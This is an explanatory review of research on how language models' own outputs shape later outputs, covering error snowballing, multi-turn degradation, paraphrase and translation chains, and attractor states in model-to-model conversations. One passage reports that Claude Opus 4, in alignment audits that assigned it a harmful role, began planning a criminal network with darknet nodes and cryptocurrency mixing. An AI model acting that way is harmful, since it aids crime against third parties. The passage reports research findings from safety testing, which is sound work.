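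In the pigeonholing test, copying explains much of the damage. Seven open models were shown the same wrong option five times on a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Between 65% and 94% of their wrong answers then matched it, compared with a third if the errors had been spread evenly. In the running sum, the right answer changes every turn, so the planted errors make new mistakes more likely instead. A loop that retries one problem is closer to the pigeonholing test, while a loop that works through a long list is closer to the running sum.

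Errors planted within a single chain of reasoning often don't lead to a wrong answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the researchers changed one step in a correct solution, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model ended with a wrong answer in 27.8% of cases, corrected the error in 26.9%, and reached the right answer without acknowledging the error in 45.3%. These shares depend on how the outcomes are classified, and under a simpler set of rules the share of wrong answers was 43.0%. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that reasoning models often recover from an injected error.

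*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that errors in reasoning traces tend to cluster. The chance of an error was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. Nobody planted these errors, so a difficult stretch of a problem could have produced several in a row without any of them causing the next.

### Snowballing and getting lost in conversation

Researchers studied this kind of failure before agents and thinking models existed. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether 9677 is prime. The models nearly always answered before explaining. GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime, then justified this by claiming that it equals 13 × 745. When asked separately whether 13 divides 9677, it correctly answered no.

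Across three sets of 500 questions, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims when asked about them in a new conversation, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models made these claims to stay consistent with a wrong first word, rather than from lack of knowledge. The comparison is suggestive, but every claim they checked was false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would also have scored well. Checking a factor is also easier than finding one. Instructing the models to reason before answering greatly reduced their errors, though most of the remaining wrong answers contained false claims that the models could reject when asked separately.

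A wrong first answer can also affect a longer conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one at a time. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that responds before the user mentions the melting will answer three hours. The right answer is five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour. To reach it, the model has to abandon the reply already in its context.

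Across 15 models and six tasks, performance fell an average of 39% when the instructions arrived in pieces over several messages. When the same pieces arrived together in one message, models kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instructions lost little information. Scores in the best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Early guesses might explain this, since a run that starts with a correct guess has no early mistake to undo. Laban and colleagues found that models relied too heavily on earlier wrong attempts, but also listed other causes, such as overlooking the middle turns.

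The two thinking models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the rest. Their replies were about a third longer than the other models', and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions that the model could later mistake for the user's requirements. Thinking models' immunity to errors in their own history on the running-sum task therefore doesn't carry over to conversations where the model has to guess what the user wants.

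Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, measured the effect of a model's own replies more directly, by removing them and keeping the user's messages. On 48 mathematics problems revealed in pieces, GPT-4o-mini succeeded 69% of the time with its replies in the context and 90% without them. Mistral-7B's success rate rose from 6% to 35% when its replies were removed. Llama 4 Scout showed a smaller difference that could be due to chance. Removing the replies also shortens the context, so errors may not explain the whole gap. Mistral often kept asking for more information after it had received everything, which looks more like repeating its earlier requests than building on an earlier error.

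Şenol also ran 100-turn conversations about budgets, stock levels and similar records. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions got no harder. It stayed 52 to 59 percentage points higher when the model received a correct summary of the records instead of the history. The decline is much steeper than in most of the other studies. Şenol doesn't attribute it to self-conditioning, because the summary removed the old replies, shortened the context and supplied the right figures all at once.

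Newer models still have trouble in conversation. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 with users who change their request partway through, and found that performance dropped by up to about 30% compared with a single complete request. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long dialogues, turning on thinking raised scores by 7 to 14 points in all five model families that had the option. Neither result shows how much of the remaining trouble comes from the models' own errors.

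Earlier replies can also be useful. In *Hy-MultiTurn*, keeping them helped models remember minor constraints in one type of test, while removing them reduced self-generated mistakes in another. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the harm from a real conversation. A user asked for code that plotted data with one method, UMAP, and later asked for another, t-SNE. The model carried over a distance setting from its UMAP code, which caused a bug, but it wrote correct code when the earlier reply was removed from its context.

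### From a running sum to an agent's work

An invented task like the running sum is good for establishing a cause because researchers can change the errors, hold everything else fixed and score the next answer without relying on anyone's judgement. This is much harder with an agent, because several actions may be reasonable at any point. Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in the transcripts of failed agent runs, but had to infer it from people's descriptions of what went wrong.

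The size of the effect is less likely to carry over to agents. The user in the running sum never objects to a wrong total, whereas an agent often gets an error message or a failed test. Gumaan's game experiments suggest that a record of such feedback can make a likely mistake less likely. Agents can also reread a file or rerun a calculation, which would stop an error like Serval's wrong counter from persisting. But an agent's errors can change the files and records it works with, so correct reasoning at the next step may start from false information.

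Planted errors may also differ from a model's own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to correct artificial mistakes, but the skill transferred poorly to the models' own mistakes. Even when a model detected its own error, it often repeated it. A random wrong total may be easier to reject than a plausible one, so planted errors may understate the problem.

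A closer test for agents would start from real transcripts. Researchers could replace some of the agent's failed steps with successful ones of the same length, restore the files to the same state for the original and edited transcripts, and let the agent continue from each. Any difference in its later error rate would come from the text of its history and not from damage the earlier errors had done.

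## Chains in which each output becomes the next prompt

In a replacement loop, the model receives only the latest of its earlier replies, whereas in most of the experiments with planted errors it received many of them. The chain follows the rule a(t+1) = F(a(t)), where a(t) is the text of round t and F is a fixed instruction, such as "rephrase this text", plus one call to the model. Round 3 can affect round 5 only through the text of round 4. This makes the replacement loop the easiest kind to analyse, and researchers have borrowed terms for it from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of applying one rule repeatedly.

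### Fixed points, cycles and contraction

A fixed point is a text that F returns unchanged, so F(a) = a. In a cycle, the chain repeats the same few texts in the same order. A cycle of two has F(a) = b and F(b) = a. F is a contraction if it brings any two texts closer by at least a constant factor, for example by halving the distance between them. If F is a contraction, repeating it leads every chain to the same fixed point. A chain diverges if it keeps moving to new texts and never settles.

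Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, give a short example of a cycle. Two small models repeatedly rephrased the sentence "We begin with a prologue", using greedy decoding. Every version ended in "with a prologue", so the table shows only the opening words:

| Round | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | We begin … | We begin … |
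| 1 | We start … | The story commences … |
| 2 | We begin … | The narrative begins … |
| 3 | We start … | The story commences … |
| 4 | We begin … | The narrative begins … |

Qwen returns to the starting sentence in round 2. Greedy decoding gives the same output for the same input, so the chain will alternate between these two sentences forever. Llama never returns to the starting sentence, but its round 3 repeats round 1, so it cycles too. Neither chain stops at a fixed point, probably because returning the same sentence would violate the instruction to rephrase it. With random sampling, Qwen might write "We open with a prologue" and leave its cycle.

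### Measuring how far a text has moved

The simplest measurement is to count the distinct texts in a chain, as Geng and colleagues did. This finds exact cycles but treats two sentences as different even if only a comma has changed. Edit distance measures how much two texts differ by counting the characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other, usually divided by the text's length. Changing "begin" to "start" in a 25-character sentence replaces five characters, a distance of 0.2. But edit distance ignores meaning, so changing "legal" to "illegal" counts as only two insertions.

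Researchers compare the meanings of texts using sentence embeddings. A separate model, trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, converts each text into a list of several hundred numbers. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers can then measure how similar each text in a chain is to the previous text and to the first, and how widely the embeddings of a group of texts spread around their average.

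Unrelated sentences often have a high cosine, so Tacheny rescales the cosines to match people's ratings of how similar pairs of sentences are.

### Forgetting the starting text

Perez and colleagues ran 1,800 telephone-game chains, five for each combination of six models, three instructions and 20 starting texts written by people. The instructions were to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. Software scored every text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty and length.

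One starting text was an angry, insulting comment to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. After 50 rounds with GPT-3.5, the insults were gone from all three chains. Only the rephrasing chain still dealt with the quarrel, in a calm message ending a friendship. The inspiration chain ended with advice about authentic relationships, and the continuation chain ended with a tribute to a friend who had died.

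To measure this forgetting, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores:

final score = I + s × initial score

The strength of the attractor is 1 − s, and its position is I/(1 − s). Suppose, with invented numbers for difficulty in years of schooling, that I is 9.6 and s is 0.2. The attractor then has a strength of 0.8 and a position of 12 years. A text that starts at 20 years ends at 13.6, and if the same line holds for another 50 rounds, it moves to 12.3.

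Toxicity had stronger attractors than length, by 0.24 to 0.47 on this scale from 0 to 1 (a 95% credible interval). Toxicity scores quickly converged near zero, so toxicity has a gain well below one in these chains. Length depended more on the model: texts tended to shrink with GPT-3.5 and grow with GPT-4o-mini. Comparisons between models can also change after the first round. When the task was to take inspiration from the text, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's at first, but after nine rounds Llama3-8B's were much less toxic.

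A strength near 1 shows that the starting score no longer matters, but not that the chains have converged, because the slope would also be zero if every chain changed at random. For toxicity, the narrow peak near zero shows that the chains did converge. For positivity, the final scores from two Llama models formed two separate peaks, so the single position calculated from the line may fall between them, where few texts end up.

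Facts can disappear along with tone. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) started with a news article about library renovations that contained 26 items, including names, dates, percentages and quotations. They ran 100 chains of 100 rounds with Gemini 3.0 Flash, telling the model each time to pass on the important parts to the next agent. On average, 8.8 items survived. Names lasted longer than percentages, quotations or expressions of doubt. Most of the losses came in the first 20 rounds, which fits the instruction, since a text already cut to its important parts has little left to remove.

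Translation has no such stopping point. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) translated texts into another language and back 100 times. Accuracy declined gradually, but several times faster through Thai than through French. One text translated through Thai originally described a lorry driver who was fined after his load fell on a passing car. By round 10 a bus was being fined, and by round 100 a small car was receiving compensation. Each round can introduce a mistake that the next round can't check against the original. The steady decline looks more like accumulation than amplification, because it doesn't require one mistake to make another more likely.

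### Why paraphrases alternate

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. Each round produced ten candidates, and the most probable one became the next input. The chains tended to settle into alternation, with each text resembling the one from two rounds earlier more than the one just before it.

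For example, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased a sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. The filibuster was a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" again in round 9. The cycle wasn't exact, because "majority" became "simple majority" in round 8 and stayed that way in round 9.

They score the alternation by averaging the edit distance between each text and the one two rounds earlier, and subtracting the average from 1:

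τ = 1 − average of d(T(i), T(i−2))

A chain that alternates exactly between two texts has a τ of 1. Scores included 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A chain stuck at a fixed point would also score 1, so τ has to be read alongside the distance between neighbouring texts. Wang and colleagues compared every pair of rounds and found that the even rounds resembled one another, as did the odd rounds.

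Wang and colleagues suggest that the model returns to the text from two rounds earlier because paraphrasing is reversible. If b is a good paraphrase of a, then a is usually a good paraphrase of b. The instruction discourages the model from repeating b, which leaves a as one of the most likely answers. The model can't be copying a, because a is no longer in its context. In support of their explanation, they found that as the chain went on, each text became easier to predict from the one that followed it. When they showed the model the previous text as well as the current one and asked for a version that differed from both, the chains settled into cycles of three.

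Here, using "safeguard" in one round seems to make the word less likely in the next and more likely in the one after. By contrast, when sentences repeat in a growing transcript, every copy makes the next one more likely.

The alternation persisted at temperatures up to 1.5, when the instruction was chosen at random from four, and when the chain switched among four models. Wang and colleagues also altered 5% of the text after each round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

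Passing on the most probable of ten candidates removes much of the randomness that a high temperature adds. Passing on a random candidate instead weakened the chain's alternation between two similar groups of sentences, with little loss of meaning. Geng and colleagues passed on a single output sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and found many more distinct sentences over 50 rounds than with greedy decoding. The two findings are compatible because sampling can prevent exact repeats while the chain still alternates between the two groups.

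### Paraphrase and negation with the same model

Tacheny tested how much the instruction matters by running two chains with the same model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, at a temperature of 0.8. Both started from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." and ran for 50 rounds. One instruction was to make the sentence slightly more natural while preserving its meaning exactly. The other was to summarise the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way.

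In the paraphrasing chain, similarity between neighbouring texts stayed between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the first sentence levelled off near 0.75. In the negation chain, similarity between neighbouring texts was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the first sentence was usually below 0.2.

Tacheny then searched for clusters, which are stretches of the chain where each text has a similarity of at least 0.8 to the one before it and the whole group stays within a set radius. A cluster can continue through up to two violations in a row. The paraphrases formed five clusters at a radius of 0.1, two at 0.2 and one at 0.3. The negations formed none at any radius. Tacheny therefore classifies the paraphrase chain as contractive and the negation chain as exploratory.

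The chains don't fully support either label. A contraction in the mathematical sense brings different starting texts closer together, and testing for that requires more than one starting sentence. The paraphrasing chain also kept changing in content. None of the published texts from before round 20 mentions emotion, but all of those from round 24 to round 50 do. The idea probably entered by chance and then stayed because the model was instructed to preserve the meaning of the previous text in each round.

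The negation chain looks more like a cycle than like wandering. From round 33 to round 38 it alternates between describing reality as objective and as subjective, and from round 39 to the end between order and chaos. Tacheny's cluster rule can't detect this because it requires neighbouring texts to be similar. Comparing each text with the one two rounds earlier, as Wang and colleagues did, would be a better test. The two instructions clearly led to different behaviour, but repeated negation may still settle into a cycle.

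### What decides where a chain goes

The strongest evidence on instructions comes from chains of small computer programs, which researchers can compare exactly, without embeddings. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had a model modify a program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, good or bad. They counted distinct programs and also distinct skeletons, meaning a program's structure without details such as whether it turns left or right. The table shows averages for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite over 30 chains per instruction, with a conventional method that makes random changes for comparison:

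| Instruction | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications. | 269 | 140 |
| Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications. | 52 | 6 |
| Produce a program that has been slightly restructured. | 44 | 16 |
| Generate a program with a small mutation applied. | 52 | 1.7 |
| Random changes without a language model | about 270 | about 143 |

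The random changes show that the programming language allowed many new programs, so the repetition came from the model and its instruction. Of 150 chains covering 50 wordings of the instruction, 87% visited fewer than 20 skeletons. The effect of a wording was hard to predict, and instructions with similar meanings sometimes produced very different results.

The choice of model also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six distinct programs, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning turned on produced about 300. Gurkan and colleagues ran only one chain for each pairing of model and instruction, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. The size of the starting program made only a modest difference.

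Freer instructions can make a chain's starting text lose its influence sooner and also lead to more new texts along the way. Perez and colleagues' results therefore need not contradict the idea that freer instructions keep a chain exploring, though they seem to. Perez and colleagues found that attractors were stronger, by 0.22 to 0.42, when the model continued a text than when it rephrased one. Asking Llama3-8B for "radical" changes instead of "very minor" ones also strengthened the attractors for everything except length. But they measured how little the starting text mattered in the end, whereas Gurkan and colleagues counted how often a chain returned to old programs.

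Raising the temperature can also strengthen attractors or make the outputs more varied. It strengthened the attractors for Llama3-8B when the task was to rephrase a text or take inspiration from it, but not when the task was to continue it. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, sampling produced more distinct sentences than greedy decoding. Both effects are unwelcome when the goal is to preserve a text. Mohamed and colleagues found that lower temperatures and stricter instructions reduced the loss of facts.

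The length of the starting text can also affect how much a chain varies. With GPT-4o-mini and random sampling, longer sentences from books produced more distinct paraphrases (a correlation of 0.64). For Llama-3.1-8B with sentences from film scripts, the correlation was close to zero.

### How far the borrowed terms apply

With random sampling, F is not a function in the usual sense, because the same text can lead to many next texts. A sampled chain may stay near one text for a long time and still be able to move away. Geng and colleagues also point out that chains are not guaranteed to all end up in the same set of texts. Many of these experiments exclude the least likely tokens from sampling, which can make some texts impossible to reach from others.

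Randomness also makes a single run weak evidence. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) ran pairs of identical 30-step loops with GPT-4o-mini. The loops kept their earlier text, yet the two runs in a pair ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Tacheny reports one run per instruction. The gap in similarity between the two chains is probably too large to be chance, but the number of clusters might well change in a rerun.

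A chain should also return to an attractor after a disturbance. This is hard to test in a replacement loop because any text the researcher inserts becomes the entire next state. Kaplanski found that such insertions changed the final cluster in nearly every replacement run. When the model saw the inserted text for one round but the text didn't replace the state, only 12–32% of runs ended in a different cluster, so most of the apparent fragility came from overwriting the state.

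The length of a run limits what we can learn from it. In Gurkan and colleagues' chains, the number of new programs usually levelled off after 50 to 100 steps, so a 15-round experiment could miss slower changes. Perez and colleagues tested their method by using the first ten rounds to predict the texts at round 50, and judged from graphs that the predictions were good. This test supports their estimates for 50 rounds, but it does not support estimates for 5,000 rounds.

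Conclusions about distance also depend on the embedding. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, similarity to the original article fell only moderately while two thirds of the facts disappeared. Tacheny argues that rescaling the similarity scores would not change how a chain is classified, as long as pairs of texts stay in the same order of similarity. This is true if the thresholds are rescaled too, but a different embedding model could change the order. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* repeated its analysis of conversations with a second embedding and found a similar pattern. Studies of chains of rewritten text need the same check.

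### Agents that receive new information

Tacheny includes autonomous agents among the systems that follow a(t+1) = F(a(t)). An agent with tools is closer to a(t+1) = F(a(t), o(t)), where o(t) is the latest observation, and most agents also keep their earlier text.

Suppose a number x stands in for the text, and x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u, where u is new information from an observation. If u is always 3, x settles at 6 from any starting value. If u then changes to 5, x moves to 10. The rule is a contraction throughout, so the effect of the starting value halves at each step, but x still responds to u. A model that quickly forgets its starting text could therefore still work well in an agent, provided that useful observations keep arriving and the model uses them.

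An experiment with people shows how new evidence can prevent the drift towards the prior that iterated learning predicts. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which groups of eight took turns at unfamiliar video games. Each player had two lives and could test any advice they had received against the game before writing their own for the next player. These chains improved about as quickly as individuals with unlimited lives.

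An agent comes closest to a replacement loop when it repeatedly compacts its own history. If the first summary omits a figure, the second can't include it unless the agent looks it up again, and an expression of doubt may be lost even sooner than the claim it qualified. Feedback that never changes has a similar effect, as with the ReAct agents that kept receiving "Nothing happens".

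## Models left to talk to copies of themselves

Two copies of a model in conversation get no outside information after the opening prompt, much like a chain of paraphrases. But each copy keeps the whole conversation, so a theme from the second message is still in context at the thirtieth. *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, a post on a personal blog, describes a very simple program of about 300 lines that links the copies. After the blogger's opening message, "Hello there.", conversations between copies of three Claude models reliably settled into a few patterns that were hard to break out of.

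Developers train these models to answer people's requests. Here the incoming messages come from another assistant that is also waiting for a request.

### Claude Opus 4 and "spiritual bliss"

The best-known result comes from Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports on tests of the model. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. Kyle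 Fish, who set up the experiments, recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that basically all the conversations went through the same stages, though their exact end points differed.

Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns. Nearly all of them contained spiritual vocabulary. "Consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, or about three times a turn, and "eternal" appeared 54 times. Some of the averages are misleading. A spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but 2,725 of its 3,000 uses came from a single conversation. It appeared in only 32 others, with an average of about nine uses in each, so runaway repetition of that kind was rare.

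These are totals for whole conversations, so they don't show how fast any theme grew. The evidence for growth comes from the order of the stages and from a variation in which either copy could end the conversation. Those conversations lasted about seven turns and covered consciousness and gratitude, but usually ended before any spiritual language, emoji or silence. The last stage therefore appeared mainly when the software kept the conversation going after the copies would have ended it.

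The state also appeared in tests where the model had a task. In automated tests of its alignment, some of which assigned it a harmful role, Opus 4 reached the state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one interaction, where an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, the model began by planning a criminal network with darknet nodes and cryptocurrency mixing, and ended with short lines of Buddhist verse. Rodriguez, who interviewed Fish, also describes the state arising in conversations that began as adversarial. One would expect an attractor to be reached from such different starting points. Still, most interactions with a task did not reach the state within 50 turns, so the attractor was much weaker when the model had something to do.

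### The theme changed with later models

Anthropic repeated the experiment with several models for the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns, which opened with different phrasings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The researchers classified each conversation by its main topic and by how it ended:

| Model | Most common topic | How conversations ended |
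|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself (50%) | Exchanges of single emoji (about 65%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | How far the exchange was a performance (46%) | Exchanges of single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty, mostly about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

The Haiku 4.5 figure for endings is an estimate from Anthropic's chart, published in a set of notes called *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*.

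Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of those with Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. Models from the 4.5 generation onwards never reached the bliss ending. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, Opus 4.5 averaged 0.2, and Mythos Preview averaged 37.

The 2025 and 2026 figures are hard to compare. The 2025 figure of 90–100% counts every conversation that moved into the subject of consciousness. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* reports about 35% for Opus 4 in the later test, but counts only conversations where consciousness was the main topic. The 2026 definition of bliss (long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji) also seems narrower than the 2025 description.

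One Mythos Preview conversation shows the newer pattern. The copies asked about each other's experience, discussed whether their uncertainty was genuine or performed, and wrote a sonnet together. They then tried to stop but kept sending messages. After one sent a handshake emoji and promised to let any further symbol be the last word, the other thanked it at length, and a turtle emoji followed.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a chapter on model welfare but lists no section on self-interactions. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards, wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the next model's welfare assessment had few surprises. The Mythos Preview figures are therefore still the most useful for comparing models.

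### Debates between copies and between different models

All the conversations described so far involve Claude models, and most of them began with open-ended prompts. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models from several developers debate 20 topics, including zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty. In each 20-turn debate, one participant received reasons to support a position and the other received reasons to oppose it. The participants were copies of the same model in self-play and different models in mixed play. Ko and Geiping also ran Claude Opus 4.5 in self-play, but for only ten turns because of the cost.

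The researchers converted every reply into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so that they could compare style and approach across topics such as zoos and taxes. In self-play, the models' replies started close together, but each model's replies moved towards their own region as the debates went on. The regions were similar when the researchers repeated some of the debates three times and when they replaced the two opposing roles with a neutral one.

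Ko and Geiping calculated a basin separation score to measure how distinct the regions are. For each model, they divided the average squared distance between its final replies and those of the nearest other model by the average squared distance between its final replies and their centre. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score, 4.08, which means the average squared distance to the nearest model's final replies was about four times the average squared distance to its own centre.

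The score can't fall below one, because the distance in its numerator already includes the model's own spread. Two models with identical sets of endings would score about 2. The fact that all the models scored above one therefore doesn't show that their regions are separate, though Ko and Geiping take it as evidence that they are. Four of the eight models scored below 2, including Grok 4.1 at 1.55. The endings of Grok's nearest neighbour, Gemini Flash, are tightly packed and fall within the much wider area that Grok's cover, so Grok's low score doesn't mean that the two models end in the same way.

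A silhouette score is a fairer test. It measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how much closer each ending is to others from the same model than to those from the nearest other model. Grouping the endings by model gave 0.066, which is barely positive but well above what random labels would produce. Grouping them by topic gave −0.032. The models therefore have characteristic ways of ending a debate, but these overlap a great deal.

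They also differ in how much they resemble attractors. If a model's debates were all converging on the same end state, its replies on different topics should become more alike. Replies did become more alike for three of the eight models. The spread across topics fell to 60% of its first-turn value for Gemini Flash but rose to 2.6 times its first-turn value for Claude Opus.

### Which partner moves more

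In mixed play, Ko and Geiping measured each model's pull, which is how far it moved from its own self-play ending towards its partner's. A pull of 0 means the model ended where it would have in self-play, and a pull of 1 means it ended where its partner would have. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.67. However, GPT-4.1 nano had only one partner, GPT-4o mini, so other models may not influence it as much.

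The two models' pull on each other was often unequal. When GPT-4o mini debated Claude Haiku, its pull was greater than Haiku's by 0.51, about half the distance between their usual endings. Haiku's pull was clearly greater than that of Gemini Flash, Nemotron or Grok. The difference between Haiku and Qwen 3.5 was too small to distinguish from zero.

Part of the pull could be a statistical effect. If a model's self-play debate about zoos happened to end unusually, a rerun would probably end closer to the model's average, and therefore often closer to the partner's ending, even if the partner had no influence. This effect makes models with more variable endings look easier to influence. Claude Haiku's endings vary more across topics than those of GPT-4o mini or Gemini Flash, so its advantage over those two is probably real.

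On average, partners' endings were 24% closer together than their self-play endings on the same topic. Some of that closeness must come from content, since partners in one debate discuss the same points, while the self-play endings come from separate debates.

Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored the replies for traits such as flattery and agreement. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself the most, scoring 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.12 for the next model. Other models also did this more when paired with Haiku than in self-play. Anthropic had found the same tendency in Haiku 4.5, using different prompts and no debate. This agreement between two research groups with different set-ups is better evidence for a model-specific theme than the separation scores are.

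A model may also have more than one end state. *Mapping LLM Attractor States* (Bricknell, 2026), which Ko and Geiping cite, reports several distinct clusters for DeepSeek-V3 and finds that the starting conversation predicts which one the model reaches.

### A small bias, reflected back

Scott Alexander's essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) offers the explanation closest to amplification. Alexander suggests that training Claude to be friendly, open-minded and curious made it "kind of a hippie", with a slight tendency to talk about consciousness and bliss. The tendency is too weak to show in an answer about flatworm genetics. But when two copies talk, each replies to a message that already shows the tendency, and its reply shows it slightly more strongly.

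The essay compares these conversations to what happened when users asked ChatGPT to reproduce an image, then to reproduce the result, hundreds of times. The people in the images ended up as grotesque caricatures of Black people, and everything else disappeared. Alexander guesses that the image generator had a slight bias towards adding diversity, which was almost invisible in any single picture but grew as each output became the next input.

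How quickly this can happen depends on the gain. If each reply makes the tendency 5% stronger, it is about four times as strong after 30 turns, and at 20% it is about 240 times as strong. So a tendency that is barely noticeable at first can take over a 30-turn conversation only if the gain is well above one.

If this explanation is right, the final theme should be faintly present from the start, grow steadily and then level off, and a partner without the bias should slow the growth. The variety of themes across models fits this explanation, since different training would produce different biases. But in open-ended conversations, the interest in consciousness is already clear at the start. In an opening message that Anthropic published, Opus 4 asks what kind of consciousness or experience the other copy has. The later move to gratitude and bliss is the part that needs explaining.

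Ko and Geiping's debates give mixed support for reflection. Agreement with the previous message rose from 0.28 in the first few turns to 0.69 in the last few, on a scale from −1 to 1, even though most participants had been told to take opposite sides. Hedging fell from 0.39 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two assistants would plausibly reinforce friendliness in each other. But when copies of a model debated without assigned sides, their opinions settled at a level characteristic of the model and didn't become steadily more extreme. If reflection is at work, its gain must be above one for agreement but not for opinions. A simpler possible explanation for the rise in agreement is that each model becomes more agreeable as a conversation gets longer, whatever its partner writes.

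### Nothing else to respond to

Another explanation is that the drift comes less from the partner than from the lack of a task. Anthropic observed that all the models lacked direction when they had no external objective. Some pairs of copies invented a small project, but it faded within a few turns, and they then tried to end the conversation or fell into repetitive loops. If the missing task is the main cause, new information or a real task should prevent the drift, and a single copy with an uninformative partner should drift much as a pair does.

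The first prediction fits the tests that gave Opus 4 assigned tasks, where the bliss state was much less common even though the model had up to 50 turns to reach it. Opus 4 also had a different conversation partner in those tests, so the tasks may not explain the whole difference.

Anthropic came close to testing the second prediction when it had a user repeatedly send Mythos Preview the word "hi". For about seven turns, the model remarked on the pattern. Then it began writing stories, fun facts or newsletters, which escalated over 50 to 100 turns. In one conversation, eleven animals in a land called "Hi-topia" set out to confront a villain named "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". In another, an emoji tower gained one floor with every "hi", which is steady growth rather than amplification. Eventually the replies shrank to one or two emoji, or to "hi".

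The user's messages never became more intense, so the escalation must have come from the model's own earlier replies or from the growing number of greetings. A conversation can therefore escalate without two copies reflecting each other's enthusiasm. The partner may still influence the theme. When Anthropic tried the same thing with Opus 4, the model listed fun facts about each number, whereas copies of Opus 4 talking to each other usually ended in spiritual language. This was a single informal test, so the contrast is only suggestive.

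### A drift towards predictable text

The shrinking replies suggest a third explanation, which is that the conversation loses entropy, meaning that the next piece of text becomes easier to predict. Text in the context tends to make itself more likely to appear again, so a phrase that both copies have used several times is likely to return, and each repetition adds to the effect. On this view, the conversation drifts towards short, repetitive messages whatever its subject, and the spiritual theme is incidental.

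This explanation works best for how the conversations ended. Across Anthropic's models, they most often ended in exchanges of emoji, and others ended in blank space. The conversation with 2,725 spirals is an extreme case. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 usually discussed different subjects but mostly ended the same way, as one would expect if the subject mattered little.

Repetition explains the middle of a conversation less well. Before they fell silent, copies of Opus 4 wrote long, elaborate messages about fractals, holograms and cosmic participation, which repetition alone wouldn't produce from a greeting. Most Mythos Preview conversations also ended in coherent sentences. Those sentences may still have been highly predictable, since one attempt to say goodbye is much like another, but topic labels and emoji counts can't show whether they were. A better test would record the probability the model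 assigned to each message it wrote. If the explanation is right, the messages should become more probable from turn to turn, and sampling with more randomness should delay the decline.

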